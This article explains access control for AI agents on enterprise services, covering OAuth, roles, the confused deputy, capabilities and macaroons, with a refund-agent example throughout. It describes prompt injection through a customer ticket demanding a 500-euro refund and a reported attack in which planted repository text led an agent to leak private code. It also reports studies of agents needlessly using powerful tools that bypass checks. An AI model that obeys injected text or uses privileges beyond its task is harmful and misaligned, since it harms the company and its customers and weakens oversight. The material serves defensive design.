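# Capability-based access control and revocable identity for AI agents on enterprise services

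## How does a program show who it is and what it may do?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources, and what they may do with them. Its first purpose, on the shared computers of the 1960s, was to protect each user's files from other users' mistakes or malice. Companies now face a similar problem with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools or services to call in pursuit of a goal. An agent connected to a payment service, a mail system or a customer database can make lasting changes outside itself, such as sending a payment or message, or deleting a record.

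Companies often let an agent log in with an employee's account, or with one that an administrator set up for a fixed program. Either account may permit far more than the agent's task requires. Security researchers offer two main remedies. One is the capability, an unforgeable credential that names a resource and grants the right to perform stated operations on it. The other is a separate identity for the agent, which the company can revoke without locking anyone else out.

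A retailer might have a support agent that reads customers' tickets. A clerk named Dana has allowed the agent to refund up to 50 euros on order 4711, a lamp that arrived cracked.

### One refund, from ticket to payment

The agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that turns some of the model's text into calls to other programs. The code first requests the customer's message from the ticket system and sends an access token with the request. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a caller presents to a service with each request. The ticket system checks the token and returns the message. The model reads the message and proposes a call to refund 40 euros on order 4711.

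That call goes to a refund server, a small program that the retailer runs. The agent communicates with the server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The agent's code acts as the client, and the server gives it access to the tools. In July, the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

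When the agent first contacts the refund server, it has no token for that server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces such a cold start for an office assistant that fetches a document, and the refund can follow the same steps. The refund server rejects the first request and points the agent's code to a document that names the authorization server it trusts, which issues access tokens and decides what they permit. The agent's code then contacts the authorization server. Dana logs in and approves, the authorization server issues a token for use only at the refund server, and the agent's code repeats its request with the token attached.

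The refund server then checks that the token is genuine and still in date, that the authorization server issued it for this server, and that it covers refunds. If any check fails, the refund server rejects the call. If they all succeed, it calls the payment service. It must not forward the agent's token, so it presents its own credential, a key that the payment company gave the retailer. The payment service checks the key and moves the 40 euros.

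Dana logs in once, near the start. The remaining steps form a service-to-service path, a chain of calls between programs in which no person logs in at each step. Three services on this path can refuse a request: the ticket system, the refund server and the payment service. Each checks a different credential, so approval by one does not guarantee approval by the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about documents, where permission to read one need not include permission to send it on. The payment service receives only the retailer's key, so neither Dana nor the agent appears in the payment record unless the refund server passes their names along separately.

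The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a company can't assume that any of these checks happen. A server that supports authorization must check that each token was meant for that server. Tools that run on the agent's machine and connect directly to the agent get their credentials from their environment instead.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what the caller may do. The error codes that web services return roughly follow this division, though their names don't make it clear. An MCP server returns 401, "Unauthorized", when the token is missing, expired or otherwise invalid. It returns 403, "Forbidden", when the token is valid but lacks the required permission.

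*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) illustrates what authentication needs with an imagined computer on which programs can only send each other messages. When program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The operating system adds the first number from its own knowledge of the sender, and the sender can't change it. Lampson pointed out that this number, unlike a password, needn't be secret, because knowing it doesn't help anyone send messages under it.

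The same holds for the support agent. Its model can write "I am acting for Dana" in any request, whether or not it is true, so the proof has to come from something outside the model's text. The agent also needs permission for the specific action it requests. The refund server may be right to refuse a refund on order 4712 even after verifying that the support agent is calling.

### Keys, accounts and tokens

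An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). The payment company Stripe writes in *API keys* that it uses the key both to authenticate the request and to determine what the request may reach. According to its *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. Stripe therefore recommends restricted keys, on which the account holder sets access to none, read or write for each kind of resource. These settings can't limit a key to a particular order or amount, so a key that can write refunds for order 4711 can also write them for order 4712. An account holder can also tag a key as an agent's, and by default a human reviewer then has to approve refunds before they take effect.

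A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. A program that logs in with one can use everything the account can reach, according to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*. If the retailer's refund server shares a service account with the program that produces its nightly sales report, the reporting program can also issue refunds.

OAuth is the usual system for issuing access tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) is the published standard, and *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is its draft replacement, on which MCP relies. Both address the problems of password sharing. If Dana gave the agent a password, the agent would have to store it and could do whatever Dana can do. Dana could shut the agent out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other program that used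 it. With OAuth, the agent never sees the password. The draft has four roles: the client (here the agent's code), the resource server (the refund server), the authorization server, and the resource owner, the person or organization that can grant access (Dana, or more strictly the retailer that employs Dana). A program can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person present, under a prior arrangement with the authorization server.

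In OAuth, the authorization server checks the company's policy when it issues a token, and the service then needs only to validate the token, so services don't have to keep copies of the policy or consult a central system on every call. But a token may still reflect a decision the company has since changed. The draft gives access tokens short lifetimes for a different reason, to limit the damage a leaked one can do. Hardt and colleagues also stress that OAuth does not authenticate users. A token represents what somebody granted, and a service that treats it as proof of the user's identity is relying on something the standard doesn't provide.

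A scope is a label on a token that limits what the token can be used for, such as "refunds:write". In OAuth, each authorization server defines its own scopes, and the service that receives the token has to enforce them. In practice, a scope tends to name a kind of operation, so it is poorly suited to expressing a specific limit, such as a refund of up to 50 euros on one order.

Many access tokens take the form of a JSON Web Token or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, suggest pronouncing "jot". It's a short set of statements, called claims, with a signature that exposes any later change. The refund agent's might contain these:

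```
{
  "iss": "retailer-login",
  "sub": "support-agent-17",
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the subject and the audience, which is the service meant to accept the token. The last line gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 5 December 2026. The retailer could add another claim, such as a maximum refund of 50 euros. But under the rules of Jones and colleagues, a program ignores any claim it isn't written to handle, unless its application requires otherwise. A refund server not written to handle the maximum would therefore accept the token and pay out 500 euros.

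Most of these credentials are bearer credentials, which anyone who holds them can use without further proof. The security notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them. An authorization server can instead tie a token to a secret key, so that the caller must also prove it holds the key. The OAuth 2.1 draft recommends these key-bound tokens but does not require them.

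### The access matrix

Behind all these credentials lies one table. Lampson called it the access matrix. Each row is a principal, that is, a person, agent or service to which a company can give permissions and attribute actions. (Lampson's own word was "domain".) Each column is a resource, and the cell where they meet holds the operations that the principal may perform on it. For the retailer, a small corner of it might look like this:

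| | Customer tickets | Order 4711 | Order 4712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, reply | read, refund | read, refund |
| Support agent | read | read, refund up to 50 euros | nothing |
| Sales report | nothing | read | read |

A retailer with a million orders would need a million columns, nearly all of them empty in the agent's row, so nobody stores the whole table. Lampson described two ways to split it.

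The first way is to store permissions by resource, in a column called an access control list. The list for order 4711 shows that Dana may read and refund it, the support agent may read it and refund up to 50 euros, and the sales report may read it. For each call, the service identifies the caller and looks for that name on the list, so this method depends on authentication. Large organisations often shorten the lists by giving permissions to named roles and then assigning people to those roles.

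The second is to store the table by holder. The support agent then keeps its own row as a set of capabilities, each of which pairs a resource with the operations allowed on it. The agent sends the capability for order 4711 with its call, and the service only has to check that the capability is genuine and covers the request. The service doesn't need any prior record of the agent.

Access control lists and capabilities can grant identical permissions, but they make different questions easy to answer. With access control lists, the retailer can quickly find out who is able to refund order 4711. Capabilities make it easy to see what the support agent could do if someone hijacked it, but finding everyone who can refund order 4711 then means searching through every holder. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*,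 argue that storing permissions by holder suits agents better, because agents may exist only briefly and pass work to one another, which a central list can't easily keep up with. Their paper is a design proposal, so the claim rests on reasoning rather than measurements. They also concede a serious drawback, which is that a capability is very hard to cancel if a service can check it without contacting anyone.

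An ordinary OAuth token falls between the two. The agent carries it as it would a capability, but a scope like "refunds:write" covers the refund operation in every column.

### Orders hidden in a ticket

Suppose the customer's message about the lamp ends with a line saying that the finance team has approved a refund of 500 euros on order 4712 and that the agent should issue it immediately. This is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads to make the agent follow it as an instruction. A conventional program would store the line as data without acting on it. A language model receives Dana's instructions and the customer's message as one body of text, and it may act on either.

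Zhou and Zhang note that information can influence a decision without granting any authority. The ticket is good evidence that a lamp arrived cracked, and the agent needs to take it into account. But the ticket can't approve a refund, whatever it states about the finance team.

The retailer might write "never refund more than 50 euros" into the model's instructions. This is worth doing but offers weak protection, because injected text reaches the model through the same channel and may override the instruction. Subramanian and Sengupta conclude that keys and permission checks have to stay outside the text the model processes. The model then only proposes calls. The authorization server decides what the agent may do, and a gateway outside the model enforces that decision by checking each call and allowing or refusing it. The refund server can act as the gateway, or a separate program can stand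 in front of it. Either way, having a refund tool on its list of tools doesn't give the model permission to use it on order 4712.

A gateway can check only the parts of a request that it reads. Since July 2026, web requests under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have carried the tool's name in the header, the outer part of the message. The protocol's maintainers present this as a way for gateways to authorize calls without opening the body. The order number and amount are in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can identify a refund request but can't distinguish a refund of 40 euros on order 4711 from one of 500 euros on order 4712. The restricted key at the payment service can't distinguish them either. In this set-up, the 50-euro limit applies only if the retailer's programmers have written a check for it, in the refund server or in a gateway that reads the whole call.

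Even a perfect check can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has. If instructions injected into a ticket lead the agent to refund 50 euros for a lamp that arrived intact, the refund will go through because it is within what Dana allowed.

### What the retailer needs

The retailer needs to grant narrow permission, covering one order and 50 euros for as long as the ticket is open. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ask industry how to do this when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The retailer also needs to check each call against the grant, including the order number and the amount, at a point the model can't bypass.

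When the accounts department finds an odd refund in March, the retailer must be able to trace it to the support agent and to the clerk who authorized it, which it can't do from a payment record that shows only the company's key. Finally, if the agent starts refunding orders that nobody has mentioned, the retailer must be able to withdraw that agent's access while Dana and everyone else keep working. Booth and colleagues still want advice on several questions, including how to revoke agents' keys.

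## Why do roles designed for employees fit agents badly?

Many companies already have a system that controls what each employee may do, and the quickest way to give an agent access is to add it to that system. Most use role-based access control, which gives each employee the permissions of a named role. The retailer could assign its support agent the same "clerk" role as Dana.

### How roles work

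*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes a basic model made up of users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user is a human being, and a role is a job function, such as clerk or warehouse manager. A permission allows a particular kind of access to one or more resources. A session is a period of work in which one user switches on some or all of their roles and has all the permissions of every role they have switched on.

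Roles save administrators work. If 200 clerks each need 30 permissions, an administrator who grants them individually has 6,000 entries to maintain. With a clerk role there are 230, one for each clerk and one for each permission. Having fewer entries also helps security. According to *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999), the more links between users and permissions a company manages, the greater the risk that somebody keeps access they should have lost.

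A company can also use roles to divide a sensitive task, for instance by requiring both an accounting clerk and an account manager to issue a cheque. But Sandhu and colleagues left control over sequences of operations out of their model, so a role that permits refunds also permits a second refund on the same lamp unless the retailer adds another safeguard.

### What roles assume about the people in them

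Roles work because jobs are stable. Sandhu and colleagues observed that an organization's activities usually change less often than its staff, and NIST, the US standards institute, gives the same reason for controlling all access through roles. Dana does much the same work in March as in February, but the access the support agent needs changes with every ticket. The cracked lamp requires a refund on one order, while the next ticket may require a new delivery address or only a reply. A role that covers all these tickets gives the agent more access than any one of them requires.

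Companies correct badly fitting roles through periodic reviews. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, notes that companies often review employees' permissions only once a quarter. An agent run that handles one ticket may last a few minutes, so thousands of runs can start and finish between two reviews.

Reviews don't work especially well for employees either. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a security vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that account holders used only 1% of their permissions. They also point out that excess permissions persist because their holders never use most of them. This probably explains why companies get away with such broad roles. Dana, for example, may be able to refund any order in the shop but has no reason to try.

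Agents can also do damage faster than employees. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy and takes two minutes over each refund can make 30 mistakes in an hour, while an agent that takes two seconds can make 1,800. Silverlock warns that an agent with access to a database and the internet could copy a table to an outside address before monitoring tuned to human activity can react.

Finally, employees are accountable for what they do. Dana could be fired over a fraudulent refund. In the model of Sandhu and colleagues, a session belongs to one user throughout, so the company knows whom to ask. An agent, as Parkinson and colleagues remark, "has no fear of audit", and when it works for several people, the log may show only the agent's name.

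### One agent, three clerks

Suppose the support agent serves Dana and two colleagues, Emil and Farah, in a shared chat channel. All three can read tickets, but only Dana can issue refunds, only Emil can change delivery addresses, and only Farah can read fraud reports on customers. The retailer could give the agent every right that any of them has (the union), only the rights that all of them share (the intersection), or the rights of whoever is asking.

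| | Read tickets | Issue refunds | Change addresses | Read fraud reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Emil | yes | no | yes | no |
| Farah | yes | no | no | yes |
| Agent with the union | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent with the intersection | yes | no | no | no |
| Agent with the asker's rights | yes | for Dana | for Emil | for Farah |

If the retailer creates one service account and adds permissions until the agent stops failing, the agent ends up with the union of the clerks' permissions. Emil, who can't issue refunds, can then ask the agent to issue one. Anyone who can write to the agent, including a customer with a ticket, may be able to use permissions that no single clerk holds.

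If the agent has only the permissions that all the clerks share, nobody gains extra access by using it. But the agent can then only read tickets, so it can't make the 40-euro refund that Dana wants. Adding another clerk may remove permissions from this shared set but can't add any.

Using the asker's rights is the most attractive choice, and it is close to opening a separate session for each clerk. It requires a trustworthy record of who is asking. The agent's code can supply this by exchanging the clerk's token for one that names both the clerk and the agent. But if a ticket arrives and the agent starts work without anyone asking, the retailer still has to decide whose rights apply.

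Checking the asker's rights on each call doesn't control what the model has already read, even with a clerk present. Suppose Farah asks the agent to summarize a fraud report on the customer with the cracked lamp. An hour later, Emil asks in the same channel why the delivery was late, and the model mentions the fraud report. The agent made no forbidden call for Emil, because the report was already in the text it was using. Silverlock calls this the multiplayer access control problem and knows of no widely deployed system that solves it end to end. Silverlock also cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work that found privacy-violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

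The retailer could avoid the leak by running a separate copy of the agent for each clerk, with nothing shared between the copies. That is probably the right choice for fraud reports, though it removes much of the reason for having a shared assistant.

### The compiler and the billing file

Giving an agent the combined rights of several people recreates an older security problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

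Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff later changed the compiler to also collect statistics in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

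A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had the customer's authority for debugging output and Tymshare's authority for statistics, but no way to specify which one to use. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, attributes the problem to "too much ambient authority". Ambient authority is permission that applies to whatever a program does, without the program having to specify which right it is using.

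The obvious repairs don't work well. Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have good reason to write there. Refusing only BILL would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and its user's. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon needed to switch among more than two authorities.

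Hardy preferred to give the compiler a capability for STAT and have each customer supply one for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to BILL could not supply a capability for writing to it, so knowing the file's name would be useless.

### The same mistake with a refund

The retailer's refund server holds a key that can refund any order. The customer with the lamp can't issue refunds, but the ticket contains the hidden instruction to refund 500 euros on order 4712. If the model follows it and the refund server checks only that the caller has the clerk role, the payment goes through, because the role covers order 4712 just as the compiler's license for SYSX covered BILL.

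According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, confused deputies arise when a system conflates authority with designation (naming the thing to act on). The ticket names order 4712, and the agent's role supplies the authority to refund it.

The agent is more exposed to outside input than the compiler was. Tymshare's customer could choose only the file name, because the compiler's code fixed what happened next. Text in a ticket may influence whether the model calls a tool, which tool it calls, the order, and the amount.

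### Least privilege without a known plan

The standard advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. These were easy to specify for the compiler, which needed to write to STAT and to the customer's debugging file. An agent's permissions are harder to specify because the agent often works out the steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang observe that a company usually has to grant authority before the plan is complete, since the agent may discover which resources it needs only after reading others.

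Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks a coding agent to summarize the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has connected the agent with a common, broad type of token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, and the agent couldn't do that with the narrow token.

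Users who must approve each extra permission when an agent needs it soon stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's prompts. They propose giving agents a small set of permanent permissions and lending them more for short periods, at a "cost" that is visible to the model and counts against a budget. It is not yet clear how well this works.

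Permissions also have to be narrow in several ways at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data it returns, and what the agent passes to any helper. For the cracked lamp, a clerk role might determine whether the agent has a refund tool, but a typical role doesn't specify arguments such as the order number and the 50-euro limit.

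### Choosing the plan

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. They write G for the permissions in the current grant and A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires. Among the plans that would achieve the goal to an acceptable standard, the agent should look for one that satisfies

```
A(π) ⊆ G
```

In words, everything the plan requires must lie within what the company has granted.

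In one example, an assistant has to write a report and can follow either of two plans that would produce equally accurate and complete results. The first plan processes approved records locally. The second retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, in which case a tool that only trims unused permissions would remove none of them. But the task doesn't require sending data to an outside service, because the local plan can complete it without doing so.

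If no plan fits within the grant, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a more limited result or ask the user what to do. Sometimes several plans fit and none is clearly the least intrusive. One might read sensitive records locally while another sends less sensitive ones to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans with their trade-offs, because the right choice depends on the company's own priorities.

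### Deriving permissions from a plan

Software can work out which permissions an agent's plan needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. The system starts with each service's published list of OAuth scopes and the operations each scope allows. It places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first allows everything the second does and more.

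The agent then submits its plan as a list of calls. MiniScope counts the operations each scope allows and looks for the set of scopes that covers every call with the lowest total. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give that set. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A allows three operations, including the first call, and scope B allows four, including the second. Scope C allows six, including both. Choosing separately gives A and B, for a total of seven, while C alone gives six. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

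If the agent's plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before passing it on. Zhu and colleagues show how a permission prompt can expose an attack. A user asks an agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user for permission to delete messages, which gives the user a chance to notice the attack.

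Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, where it added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the commercial models found the minimal set 70% to 83% of the time and the open models 20% to 34%. They also applied MiniScope to connectors that companies had released, and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes allowing 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when scopes allowing 32 would have covered its tools.

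Counting operations treats reading a calendar's color settings and deleting a calendar as equally serious, although developers can substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set under a given measure is unique. If two sets tie, calling either one "the" least privilege is a little arbitrary.

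MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If it received only the plan that uses the outside analysis service, it would find the smallest set of permissions for that plan without looking for the local alternative. It also can't restrict an agent more narrowly than the available scopes do, so with "refunds:write" it couldn't limit the agent to order 4711. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use a permitted tool with different arguments.

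### Do agents use power they don't need?

Excess permissions would matter less if agents mostly left them unused, as Dana does. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do this in 544 simulated tasks. The agent could complete each task with any of six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. In one task, it had to record an employee's new manager, either through the normal personnel software or by writing directly to the database, which bypassed the usual checks. The first call to an ordinary tool could fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

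The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

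General safety training didn't reliably reduce needless use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It worked well for that purpose, but the rate of needless use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Training aimed specifically at the problem lowered the rate to 27% in Qwen3-8B.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models and found that the original measure misses many uses of powerful tools. It doesn't count an agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. By the original measure, the model Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18% of tasks, but it used a powerful tool at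 some point in 87%.

Parkinson and colleagues also labeled each tool with its level of privilege. With labels alone, most models tried the ordinary tools first and then often used a powerful one anyway. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. The share of tasks that one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. It still failed to do this on nearly half the tasks, and the researchers regard labels as a supplement to outside enforcement.

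These were simulations designed to tempt the models, and neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Low rates of overreach can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of the tasks in the second study, but completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Still, the results undermine the assumption that makes broad roles tolerable for employees. When a connection drops, an agent may use permissions that Dana would leave unused for years.

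### What better rules can repair

Roles still make a good outer limit on an agent's access, because administrators can review a few roles far more easily than thousands of separate tasks. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrowly defined roles may reach or change sensitive data beyond what the company intended. Sandhu and colleagues noted that their idea of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

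In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes using roles this way, with a classifier that narrows the agent's permissions for each task and rules that forbid dangerous combinations. Silverlock would start from an approved template for the task and keep only the permissions held by both the agent and the person who started the task. The agent's role might allow refunds of up to 100 euros on any order, and Dana's might have no limit. If the template allows refunds of up to 50 euros on the order named in the ticket record, the agent can refund up to 50 euros on order 4711.

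To enforce such a limit, the retailer needs rules that take account of more than the caller's role. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the caller, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, define it. The retailer's rule might be:

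```
allow a refund if
  the ticket is open
  and the ticket record names this order
  and total refunds on the order stay within 50 euros
  and the clerk on the ticket may issue refunds
```

This rule would stop the 500-euro refund. It would also stop a second refund that took the total over 50 euros, if the refund server keeps a reliable running total. The facts have to come from the retailer's own records, not from the model.

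Relationship-based access control grants permission when a suitable chain of relationships links the caller to the resource. For example, an agent working on a ticket that concerns order 4711 may refund that order, but not order 4712, because no such chain connects the ticket to it. Administrators don't have to write a new rule for each order, because the permission follows from records the shop already keeps.

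The chain can also consist of grants from one principal to another. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) shows that in this case a company can't just store who currently has access. Two agents may have the same permissions today, but one may depend entirely on a manager's grant while the other also has a grant directly from the company. If the manager loses access, the first agent should lose it too and the second should keep it.

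With good records, these rules can express almost everything Dana wanted to allow, but an agent with several jobs at once can still become a confused deputy. Suppose the agent is also working on a legitimate ticket about order 4712, for which another clerk has approved a refund of up to 50 euros. The lamp ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund 50 euros on order 4712, and the model obeys. The refund server pays because that order has an open ticket, the amount is within the limit and the clerk on the ticket may issue refunds.

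The rule allowed the refund because the agent had a right to make it. The rule could not check whether the agent was using that right for the ticket it belonged to. The retailer can fix this by letting the code that handles the lamp ticket attach only the permission for order 4711 to its calls, and by having the refund server reject any call without a permission attached.

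## What is a capability, and how can it be passed on without growing?

A capability is a permission that travels with a call and covers only the order it names. Dennis and Van Horn (1966) introduced the term in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* for computers that ran many people's programs at once. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) gives the classical definition of a capability as the name of an object paired with access rights to it.

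A program must not be able to invent such a pair. On the computers Dennis and Van Horn had in mind, the operating system kept each program's capabilities in a list that the program could use but not edit.

### Getting hold of a reference

Programmers later built languages and operating systems around this idea. In the object-capability model, a system consists of objects, which are small units of code with their own data. One object can affect another only by sending it a message, which requires a reference, an address that the sender can't make up. Holding the reference gives the sender permission, so there is no separate table of permissions.

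An object receives a reference to anything it creates (creation). It may start with references that its creator gave it (endowment). After that, it can gain a reference to an existing object only if another object that holds one passes it on (introduction).

Suppose the refund server creates an object that can only refund up to 50 euros on order 4711, and gives it a reference to the payment service. The server then gives the code handling the lamp ticket a reference to this object. The code can send the message "refund 40 euros". It can't refund order 4712, because its only reference is to the object for order 4711. It also can't bypass the limit, because it has no reference to the payment service.

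The code can also pass on part of its authority. It creates a second object that accepts refunds of up to 40 euros and forwards them to the first, and it gives a helper a reference to the second object only. This is attenuation, which means deriving a new capability that permits the same as the original or less. Even if the programmer makes a mistake in the second object, the helper can't exceed the first object's limit of 50 euros, because every refund still goes through the first object.

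*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access control lists and capabilities also differ in how permissions change. With a list, someone who can edit the list for order 4711 has to add the helper's name. In practice, permission to edit usually covers the whole list, so an agent that could admit its helper could also admit anyone else. With capabilities, the agent only passes on a capability it already holds.

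### What becomes of the confused deputy?

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because it used its own authority to write to a file that the customer had named. Miller and colleagues call the remedy "no designation without authority", meaning that a program can name a resource only by presenting a capability for it. The hidden instruction in the lamp ticket contains the words "order 4712", but those words are not a capability, so the refund server won't act on them.

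This protection depends on the retailer's own code picking the capability for each ticket. If the model chooses between capabilities for two orders, an attacker only has to get it to use the wrong one. A single token that covers both orders has the same weakness. In the proposed internet standard *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) warns that attackers can still steer an agent within such a token's scope, and advises issuers to make tokens as narrow as the task permits.

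The agent can still use the right capability for a bad reason, such as refunding a lamp that arrived intact. Niyikiza accepts that tokens don't control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. The tool also has to interpret the name correctly. If the retailer has merged two shops and now has two orders numbered 4711, the tool might refund the wrong one even though the token is valid.

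### Building a macaroon

Inside one computer, the operating system can stop programs from forging references. A capability that travels between servers is a string of data, which anyone who receives it can copy or edit, so cryptography has to protect it.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token, called a macaroon, consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and one signature.

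The signature comes from HMAC, a function that produces a short value from a secret key and a message. Someone without the key can't compute the value for a new message or recover the key from an existing value.

At 10:05, the refund server wants to allow refunds on order 4711, up to 50 euros, for ten minutes. It picks a random identifier and a secret key K, and computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant-88213")
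s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = refund")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order = 4711")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 50 EUR")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 10:15 UTC, 5 Dec 2026")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. The server gives the agent the identifier, the four caveats and s4, but none of the earlier values.

When the agent presents the macaroon with a refund request, the server looks up K, repeats the five steps and compares its result with the signature on the macaroon. If they match, nobody has altered the list. The server then tests each caveat against the request and its own clock, and pays the refund only if all of them hold.

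To get more time by removing the last caveat, a hijacked agent would need s3, the valid signature for the list that ends with the amount. But s3 was the key that produced s4, and HMAC doesn't let anyone recover a key from its output. To remove the order number from the middle of the list, the agent would need s1 to sign the later caveats again. Changing the amount from 50 to 500 fails because the server would compute a different s3 and therefore a different s4.

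Adding a caveat is easy, because the agent holds the one key it needs:

```
s5 = HMAC(s4, "amount <= 40 EUR")
```

The agent can now give a helper the identifier, all five caveats and s5. It must keep s4 secret, because a helper that had s4 could remove the new limit. Adding "amount <= 500 EUR" would gain the helper nothing, because the server still enforces the limits of 50 and 40.

In *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, López-Alt (2013) formally defined what it means for macaroons to be secure. According to Birgisson and colleagues, López-Alt then proved three versions of them secure.

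### What the chain leaves out

The macaroon doesn't count refunds, so two requests for 40 euros each would both satisfy every caveat. To limit the total refunded, the refund server still needs to keep a running sum.

Because caveats can only take permissions away, anything they don't restrict remains allowed. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service whose macaroons don't restrict operations, since reading is the only one. If the service later added a delete operation, every old macaroon would permit deletion. They recommend that the service refuse the new operation to holders of old macaroons, or write its version number into each macaroon as a caveat.

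Some conditions depend on facts that the refund server doesn't know. The retailer might want refunds to go through only while Dana is logged in, which only the staff login service can confirm. Birgisson and colleagues regard caveats of this kind, which they call third-party caveats, as their main innovation. They work as follows:

1. The refund server picks a new key r. It encrypts r together with the condition "Dana is logged in", so that only the login service can read them.
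2. It also encrypts r under the macaroon's current signature, which it can recompute later. It puts both encrypted items into a caveat and signs the caveat onto the chain as usual.
3. Before making a refund, the agent sends the first item to the login service. If Dana is logged in, the login service returns a small second macaroon, built from r and valid for perhaps a minute.
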